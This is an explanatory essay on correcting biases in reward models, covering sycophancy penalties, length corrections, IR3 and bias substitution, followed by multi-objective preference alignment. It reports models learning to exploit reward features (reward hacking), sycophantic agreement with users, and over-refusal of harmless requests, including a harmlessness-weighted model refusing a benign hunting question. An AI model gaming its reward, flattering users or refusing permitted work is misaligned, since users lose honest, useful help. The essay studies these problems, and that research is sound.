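Developers of language models often know which bias they want to remove, most commonly length or sycophancy (the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them). Several methods remove features like these from the reward itself. The main objection to these methods, for image models too, is that training may exploit a different bias instead, a problem called bias substitution.

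### Four ways to take out a named bias

The simplest way is to subtract a penalty, as Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, do:

corrected reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

The score comes from a linear probe, a weighted sum of a reward model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an answer). Papadatos and Freedman fitted the weights on labelled examples so that sycophantic answers get a positive score and others a negative one. They set λ so that, among answers to the same request, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

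They then asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked the poem. The chatbot wrote up to 32 answers to each request, and they kept the one the reward scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the feedback chosen with the original reward depended more on the user's opinion, while the feedback chosen with the corrected reward depended less on it. They did not train a chatbot on the corrected reward, so the test shows which ordinary answers score highly but not what a model would learn to write to exploit the reward.

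Fein, Lamparth and others, in *One Bias After Another* (2026), use projection instead. They average a reward model's final activations over long answers and over short answers to the same prompts, and take the difference as the direction for length. They project this direction out of the activations before the model computes its score. The score is normally the dot product of the activations with the reward's own vector, so this is equivalent to projecting the length direction out of that vector.

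Lamparth and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Fein's, later tested this method on five reward models. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to general chat prompts, with and without the correction. The corrected choices had length-adjusted win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% for four of the models, but only 46.2% for the fifth.

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and others introduced in 2024, separates length from quality while the reward model is learning. The reward model has two heads, small final layers that each produce a score. Training makes one score correlate with length and the other uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the second head's correlation with length fell to nearly zero. Chatbots trained on it scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model when their answers were equally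 long. A replication by Bu and others found no advantage, with 28% wins and 31% losses, but it compared the chatbots after the same number of training steps, when ODIN's answers were shorter.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start with a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a new reward model to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the original model. This recovers a reward that explains what training changed.
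2. Split each score into contributions from separate features, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.
3. Collect about 100 to 500 examples of exploitation, and flag the features whose average contribution to these scores is more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. Add up the flagged contributions to get the hacking part of the reward, and call the rest the clean part. Then continue training on a new reward:

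corrected reward = clean part − η × hacking part

In one test, a second known reward stood in for true quality. After ordinary training, the reward used in training exceeded this true reward by 1.86 points. IR3 cut the gap to 0.41 and raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.38. Dropping the hacking part without penalising it (η = 0) gave a gap of 0.62 and a true reward of 4.21. In a separate test of excessive caution, IR3 lowered the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

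### How a correction can pass its check and fail in training

All these results concern a bias that the researchers set out to remove, so they can't rule out bias substitution. The term comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who analyse the least-squares correction described earlier, R − g × feature. The coefficient g comes from audit data, a fixed collection of answers on which developers measure a reward. If Φ is the list of features for an answer, the full set of coefficients is:

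coefficients = (average of Φ Φᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of Φ × R)

If the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that each one's square averages one, each feature's coefficient is the average of that feature times the reward.

Suppose answers differ in two features, length (+1 for long, −1 for short) and confidence (+1 for confident, −1 for hedged). The reward model gives long answers 2 points whether they are confident or hedged, but short answers score lower when hedged. The audit data contain equal numbers of all four combinations.

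| Answer | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 2 | 0 |
| Long and confident | 2 | 0 |
| Short and hedged | −4 | −2 |
| Short and confident | 0 | 2 |

The coefficient for length is (2 + 2 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2, so the correction subtracts 2 points from long answers and adds 2 to short ones. Long and short answers now both average 0 on the audit data, so the length bias seems to be gone.

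Suppose a model starts out giving all four kinds of answer equally often and is trained with a KL coefficient of β = 1. After training, 53% of its answers are confident under the original reward and 88% under the corrected one. With the corrected reward, more than three quarters of all its answers are both short and confident. Among that model's answers, short ones score 1.9 points more than long ones on average, and refitting the length coefficient on them gives −0.76 instead of zero. This happens because the audit weighted hedged and confident answers equally, but the trained model rarely hedges.

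The fit fails here because the effect of length depends on confidence. If the reward were exactly 2 × length + confidence, least squares would return the same coefficients on any sufficiently varied data. Even then, removing the length term could change the model's confidence. If the starting model hedges more in its longer answers, a reward for length indirectly encourages hedging, so removing it makes the trained model more confident even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

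*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Zeyu Huang and others, 2025) fits a smooth curve to reward against length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues found that, for the same five reward models, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to general chat prompts. But using a reward model to pick the best answer means comparing only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

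The corrected choices won between 48% and 52% of the comparisons for all five reward models, with two below half and two slightly above. On mathematics problems, one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and length before fitting would address part of this problem. Fein et al.'s method, which finds its direction from answers to the same prompt, reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on the chat prompts.

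### A length penalty that left a model overconfident

To see whether substitution happens in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. They used a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and subtracted a penalty for length:

training reward = reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

They ran the training with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on trivia questions from TriviaQA, which require a written answer. For each trivia answer, the model also gave the probability that the answer was correct.

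| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence higher for right answers than wrong ones (0.5 = chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With λ = 8, the model also became more confident while giving many more wrong answers, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Training without the penalty caused none of this, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain it.

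The proposed mechanism is plausible. Language models tend to write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications, so a length penalty lowers the reward for including them. The reward model doesn't offset this penalty, as earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording.

The experiment shows the harm more clearly than it supports this mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from the extra wrong answers. Bolder wording alone wouldn't make a model forget trivia. The unchanged MMLU score suggests the model kept its general knowledge, but MMLU requires only single-letter answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, and they acknowledge that they used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

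The penalty was also a fixed number rather than one fitted to the reward model's bias. Without it, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, which suggests that the original bias was small. With λ = 4, the answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, when the answers were 11% shorter than before training. I therefore read this as evidence that a strong length penalty can damage other qualities, but as weaker evidence about what happens when a correction only cancels a bias.

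Sycophancy did not change significantly, though a penalty on length might have favoured it. In 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. The training experiment measured a different form of sycophancy, whether the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, so the two findings don't conflict. A correlation between two features also doesn't guarantee that removing one will increase the other.

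Other studies have also reported one bias replacing another. Miao and others (2025) retested a length penalty on three language models and found that quality still declined late in training, with the models now refusing too many requests. They showed this with examples but did not measure it against training without the penalty. Zhiheng Li and others measured the effect in image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) and found that stopping a classifier from using one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

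IR3 could have the same problem as the length penalty. Five of the 22 features that Beigi and colleagues flagged in the test on length represented unnecessary caveats, and seven of the 19 flagged in the test on excessive caution represented deference and hedging. Penalising these features could make a model overconfident. They report that the modified model's general capability scores stayed within 3% of the original's, but the MMLU results above show that such scores can hold steady while other answers get worse.

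### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality or the average level of any other bias changed.

| True quality | No other bias changed | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
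| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A further category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which audit data supplied the coefficient. "Substitution" here includes any change in another bias, even a decrease, so the term is broader than it sounds.

Their main theorem is that audit data alone isn't always enough to tell these outcomes apart. The proof uses a reward that adds one point for each unit of length, of a second bias and of quality, and a correction that removes the length term. The audit data, reward and correction are the same in every case, and only the starting model differs. The table follows this construction with β = 1 and confidence as the second bias, but reverses the sign of one correlation so that confidence rises.

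| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations describe the starting model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, a reward for length also rewards quality indirectly, and removing that reward does harm. An audit that uses other answers can't detect this, because every statistic calculated from its data is identical in all four rows, even if someone supplies the true quality of every audited answer. Adding more features or test questions to the audit wouldn't help.

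Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the theorem. If the audit answers come from the starting model and β is known, developers can estimate what training will produce by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(reward / β). The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model almost never gives, and an exploit may well be one of them.

Audit scores are still useful despite the theorem. Wen and others (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of error in their data, then compared their accuracy on a standard benchmark with the results of optimising against them. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train a model with PPO, so benchmark accuracy is a useful but loose guide to the results of training.

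### What thirty published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from rewards or preference training. None reported enough to establish a clean success.

Five of the works showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them, Huang's and Fein's, the evidence comes from new tests by Lamparth's group. In one of the other three, balancing the lengths of the training examples cut a chatbot's answers from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it. An AI judge preferred the shorter answers 25% of the time and the uncorrected chatbot's 45% of the time. Another twelve works, including ODIN, showed an improvement in the trained model's outputs but did not check enough other biases. The remaining thirteen, including Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty, did not isolate the effect on quality.

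This standard is demanding, and a method that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. Twelve of the 30 works found better outputs, which is what a developer mostly cares about. It is more telling that none of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence, although most dealt with length and earlier research had already connected length to confidence.

### Applying the test to image models

The evaluations of SRPO (Shen et al.) and D2-Align (Chen et al.) meet part of this standard. Both teams judged pictures from the trained generators, not just a fixed audit collection, and compared training with and without the correction under the same algorithm. They also measured some things they hadn't directly targeted, such as aesthetics for SRPO and several kinds of diversity for D2-Align.

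However, these measures don't track individual biases well. The SRPO study's single realism grade covers several faults, so it could rise if oily surfaces became much rarer while over-saturated colours became slightly more common. Chen and colleagues' tonal measure tracks only variation, so it would stay the same if every picture became darker by the same amount.

D2-Align is also harder to test because nobody chose which bias its learned vector should remove. That leaves no clear set of other biases to check, so an evaluation would have to cover every bias that seems likely.

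SRPO's large gain in human grades makes harmful substitution and overcorrection unlikely for the kinds of prompts in that study. But the gain doesn't show whether the exploitation stopped or some of it moved to another bias. Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect, since average saturation and brightness can be computed from images the researchers have already generated. Measuring waxy surfaces would take more work, perhaps with annotators who grade each fault separately.

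### What evaluation would be enough?

Lamparth and colleagues give the best reply to the objection in the same paper. They prove that developers can identify the outcome if they measure the average true quality and the average level of every relevant bias in the outputs of both trained models. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. In practice, measurements are noisy, so developers must also decide how small a change to ignore.

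The hard part is obtaining the measurements. Developers need a measure of quality that is independent of the reward, and a list of biases. The list will be incomplete, so a good result shows only that the exploitation didn't move to another bias on the list. For language models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also advise testing each correction on two or more starting models from different families, because the theorem shows how much the starting model can matter. Developers don't always need a full training run, because choosing the best of many answers gives a rougher version of the test.

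If quality falls, developers can look for the reason by repeating the experiment with a weaker correction, subtracting only a fraction of the fitted term, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information. For example, an answer may be long because it is thorough, and no fraction will separate thoroughness from padding.

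The objection is also no reason to prefer reweighting. In the earlier three-feature example, the weights that cancelled saturation left smoothness open to exploitation, and Hong and colleagues' reward against malformed objects lowered the aesthetic score. Any change to a reward, whether reweighting or subtracting a feature, can redirect training, but leaving the reward alone preserves a known bias.

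When developers find that exploitation has moved to a new bias, they can correct that one too. If the corrections are linear and use the same fixed reward and audit data, subtracting length and then confidence gives the same result as subtracting both at once. Developers may need to refit the coefficients on the newly trained model's outputs, because the mix of answers will have changed again.

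## Who sets the target direction when users want different things?

Every correction needs a target direction, and the target determines which part of a reward counts as bias. In the earlier toy reward of (4, 3), for detail and redness, the redness component is off-target if the user wants only detail. A user who makes pictures of sunsets wants both, with a target of (0.8, 0.6). Since (4, 3) is five times (0.8, 0.6), the reward has no off-target component for this user.

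If a developer projects out redness for everyone, the reward becomes (4, 0). This removes a bias for the first user but creates one for the second. Relative to the second user's target, the new reward has an on-target part of (2.56, 1.92) and an off-target component of (1.44, −1.92).

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model trained on everyone's choices tends to learn the preference of an average user. The alternative is to let each user state a preference.

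### Two ways to read a preference

A user who asks for 80% helpfulness and 20% brevity sets the target direction to (0.8, 0.2) in the space of reward scores. This direction defines a ray from zero along which the helpfulness score is four times the brevity score. One rule scores an answer by how far along the ray its projection falls. A second rule also subtracts the answer's distance from the ray.

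| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | Progress | Distance | Progress minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8.25 | 0 | 8.25 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 10.19 | 3.64 | 6.55 |

Progress is the weighted sum divided by a constant, the length of the vector (0.8, 0.2), so the two give the same ranking, and both rank B above A. Subtracting the distance puts A first, even though B is more helpful and briefer.

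A distance penalty is more likely to reject an improvement in the score the user cares about less. Starting from A, one extra point of brevity with no change in helpfulness adds 0.24 to the progress and 0.97 to the distance, so the penalty rejects it if each unit of distance subtracts more than 0.25. One extra point of helpfulness with no change in brevity adds 0.97 to the progress and only 0.24 to the distance, so the penalty would have to exceed 4 per unit to reject it.

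Some recent methods still use distance. *MOON-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to solve optimisation problems with several objectives. Its reward rises with progress along the user's direction and decays with distance through the term exp(−distance²), which is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a language model under a constraint that keeps its reward scores close to the user's preference vector, measured by mean squared error. By that measure alone, scores of (0.9, 0.6) would match a preference vector of (0.8, 0.2) less well than scores of (0.8, 0.2), even though they are higher on both rewards.

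The rules differ because "80% helpful, 20% brief" is ambiguous. If the percentages are weights for how much each quality matters, extra brevity should be fine as long as it doesn't make the answer less helpful. If they are the mixture the user wants, an answer can be too brief. The second reading makes more sense for features like saturation, where people often want a certain amount.

### Asking for less of something

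Wang and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, scores answers by progress alone. The user gives a vector of length one, and the reward is its dot product with the answer's scores. The vector (0.8, −0.6) asks for helpful answers that are not verbose:

reward = 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity

An answer with 70 points for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity scores 20 under this vector, while one with 62 and 40 scores 25.6. A user who cares only about helpfulness, with the vector (1, 0), would prefer the first answer.

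Wang and colleagues trained only on directions between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), where the first number is the weight on helpfulness and the second is the weight on verbosity. They saw no need to reward verbosity, because helpful answers already tend to be long. A negative verbosity weight takes the reward outside the cone that positive weights can reach.

They used the language model Mistral-7B and a reward model that rates helpfulness and verbosity separately. For each prompt, they picked five directions at random, generated 16 answers for each direction and kept the one with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers, with the direction written into the prompt, and ran the whole process four times. This produced a single model that adjusts to the direction each user specifies.

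On 2,000 test prompts, the method's Pareto front lay outside the results of a DPO-trained model and of SteerLM, an earlier method in which the user requests specific scores. Such requests can be impossible to meet. For example, there may be no summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is both extremely helpful and extremely short, whereas a direction specifies only the relative weight of each reward.

The reward model that gave these scores had also selected the training answers. When GPT-4-turbo was the judge, the new model still beat SteerLM but only roughly matched DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences. They also warn that the method may amplify any bias in the reward model.

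### Which users to train for

A model that serves many preferences has to be trained on a selection of them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that the best selection depends on the objectives. Of three fixed ways to sample the reward weights, the one that concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

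Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weights into the prompt in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains one model on the matching weighted sum. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of weights that add up to one. Before each training step, it shifts this distribution towards weights that currently lead to low weighted scores:

new α_i = α_i × exp(−η × g_i)

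Here α_i controls how much weight objective i tends to receive, and η is the step size. g_i is an estimate of how the average weighted score would change if α_i rose. With two objectives, α = (1, 1), η = 0.1 and g = (−0.5, 0.5), the average weight on the first objective rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the BeaverTails dataset and tested eleven pairs of reward weights. MAESTRO's lowest weighted score across the eleven was 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 1.08 for humour and helpfulness. The best competitor, Bone Soups, which trains one model per objective and blends their parameters, reached 0.41 and 0.67. MAESTRO still led on harmlessness and helpfulness when reward models not used in training scored the same answers. It needed 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each pair of weights.

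On a summarisation task with quality and faithfulness to the original post as the objectives, the lowest weighted score was −0.28, worse than the −0.18 for Bone Soups. A low score is also an imperfect guide to which preferences need more training, because it can mean that the model serves a preference badly or that high scores are hard to reach with those weights.

Users of MAESTRO choose the weights, but the reward models define the objectives. Lee and colleagues asked a trained model which animals people can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Someone who wants safe advice about legal hunting might well call that refusal a bias in the harmlessness reward, which changing the weights would not correct.

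### Finding the front's point on the ray

Some users do want fixed proportions, and exact Pareto search is a method for them. It first appeared in *Multi-Task Learning with User Preferences* (2020), and Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, give a fuller account. The method works with losses, which are better when lower, so a task with a higher preference should end up with a smaller loss. For preferences r_1 and r_2, it looks for the point on the Pareto front where:

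r_1 × loss_1 = r_2 × loss_2

With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the second loss should be four times the first.

Training has two phases. Suppose the losses start at 0.3 and 0.4. The first phase moves them towards the nearest point on the ray, about (0.11, 0.45), even though this raises the second loss. The second phase then lowers both losses together until no further improvement is possible. Ordinary gradient methods lower every loss at every step, so they can stop at a part of the front that the user didn't ask for. The two-phase method can also reach points in a dent in the front, which fixed weights miss.

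Mahapatra and Rajan tested their method by training a network to classify both of the smaller pictures that made up each image. For five preferences on each of three datasets, the results were closer to the requested rays and more accurate on both tasks than those of an earlier method, Pareto MTL. A plain weighted sum did worse than either. But all the methods used the same learning rate, and the weighted sum made smaller updates because opposing gradients cancelled, so it may be another of the poorly tuned baselines that Xin and colleagues suspected.

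If the ray misses the front, the search ends where the ray meets the boundary of what the model can achieve. Suppose the first loss can't go below 0.1, and the model can reach (0.1, 0.2). A user with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 would get (0.1, 0.4), because that point has the right proportions. This doubles the second loss without lowering the first.

### When one label covers several wishes

Stating a preference helps little if training has already removed what the user wants. Image generators often learn from pairs of pictures in which one is labeled the overall winner. Suppose picture A wins because it matches the prompt better (0.7 against 0.4), although picture B is more beautiful (0.6 against 0.5). Ordinary DPO makes pictures like A more likely, including A's plainer look, so the generator partly unlearns how to make beautiful pictures.

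Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, give the generator a separate result for each quality. Their method, MCDPO, trains on A as the picture to prefer when the request is "win on prompt match, lose on beauty". It also trains on B as the picture to prefer under the opposite request. The reward under each request is:

conditioned reward = sum of (weight × result × score)

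The result is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A leads by 0.3 on prompt match and trails by 0.1 on beauty. Under A's own request, the minus sign turns the beauty deficit into a gain, so with weights of one its total lead is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the trained generator makes new pictures, a user can request wins on every quality or only on selected ones.

The five qualities were the original human choice and scores from PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor. The table shows how often pictures from a trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 outscored those from the original model. All five versions were trained on the same number of pairs, 18% of the dataset. ImageReward and MPS, another preference model, were not used in training.

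| Method and training pairs | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 60.4% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| DPO, pairs without conflicts | 62.8% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| DPO, only pairs with conflicts | 56.4% | 56.6% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 57.6% | 82.9% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| MCDPO, only pairs with conflicts | 56.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 77.0% |

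Conflicting pairs clearly harm ordinary DPO, while MCDPO learns something useful from them. But discarding those pairs brings DPO close to MCDPO on average and gives it a better CLIP score. MCDPO's main advantage may be that it lets users choose which rewards to target after training. When Jang and colleagues set it to target aesthetics alone, its pictures beat the original model's 95.8% of the time on the aesthetic score but only 49.3% on CLIP.

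All these scores come from models, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of these models limits the method. Keeping the qualities separate also preserves each reward model's bias. If HPSv2 scores a glossy picture higher than its competitor, the generator learns to associate gloss with winning on HPSv2.

### Balance without a stated preference

Often nobody states a preference, so the training method has to supply a default. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a preference model that compares answers along several learned axes. When there are three axes, they interpret them roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The method calculates a GRPO advantage for each axis, normalises each one separately, and adds them using weights that depend on the prompt.

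They prove that a balanced answer gets a larger total advantage than one that exploits a single axis if:

weighted losses on the other axes > weighted gain on the exploited axis

Suppose there are three axes, each with a weight of one, and a verbose answer gains 1.5 on one of them. If it loses 0.9 on each of the other two, the total falls by 0.3 and training discourages it. If it loses only 0.6 on each, the total rises by 0.3 and training encourages it. Any weighted sum discourages an exploit only when the weighted losses exceed the weighted gains. Umer and colleagues contrast the weighted sum with a single score that always favours the exploit, but they assume that preference from the outset.

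As further protection, a monitor measures each axis's share of the variation among answers and uses the KL divergence to compare the current shares with those at the start. If the divergence exceeds 0.2, the method lowers the weight on the dominant axis and strengthens the KL penalty. For example, if all three shares start at one third, a shift to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.15, which is below the threshold. A shift to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.46, which exceeds it.

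The main test compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge and a correction for length. Llama's win rate was 56.5% after training with this method and 41.9% after GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size. Its answers were also about 15% shorter. With only one axis, the win rate was 44.2%, so most of the gain came from using several. The monitor added 3.7 points after three passes through the training data and 8.7 after five.

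Setting the monitor's threshold very low gave worse results than switching it off. Umer and colleagues explain that some prompts legitimately reward one axis more than others, so correcting early removes this real signal along with the spurious one. The monitor can detect that training has moved away from its initial balance, but not whether people would welcome the change.

### A bias or a legitimate wish?

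Subtracting a multiple of length from a reward can correct a bias or express a preference. Developers do it to remove a length bias. A user who chooses (0.8, −0.6) makes the same kind of subtraction, ranking answers by helpfulness minus 0.75 times verbosity. Another user, who wants thorough explanations, could reasonably call this a bias against long answers. The vectors are the same in each case, so no calculation on them can determine who is right.

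Preference data alone can't settle this question either. In the HPSv2 training data, GPT-4 rated the winning pictures as more vivid than the losing ones. Perhaps the annotators liked vivid colours, in which case HPSv2 learned their taste correctly, and that taste becomes a bias only when the generator serves someone else. Or perhaps the vivid pictures won for other reasons, such as better composition, and HPSv2 learned to reward vividness even though it wasn't why annotators chose them.

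To decide whether to remove a feature for everyone, developers need to ask people about that feature itself. If hardly anyone wants waxy skin, removing it for everyone is reasonable. If people disagree about vivid colours, a setting that users can change makes more sense than a permanent correction such as SRPO's.

Some choices also affect people other than the user. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a request for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, followed by a question about how to make a bomb. Few people would want someone asking that question to be able to set harmlessness to zero. A developer can let users choose within limits, such as a minimum weight on harmlessness that applies whatever the prompt says, but someone still has to set those limits.
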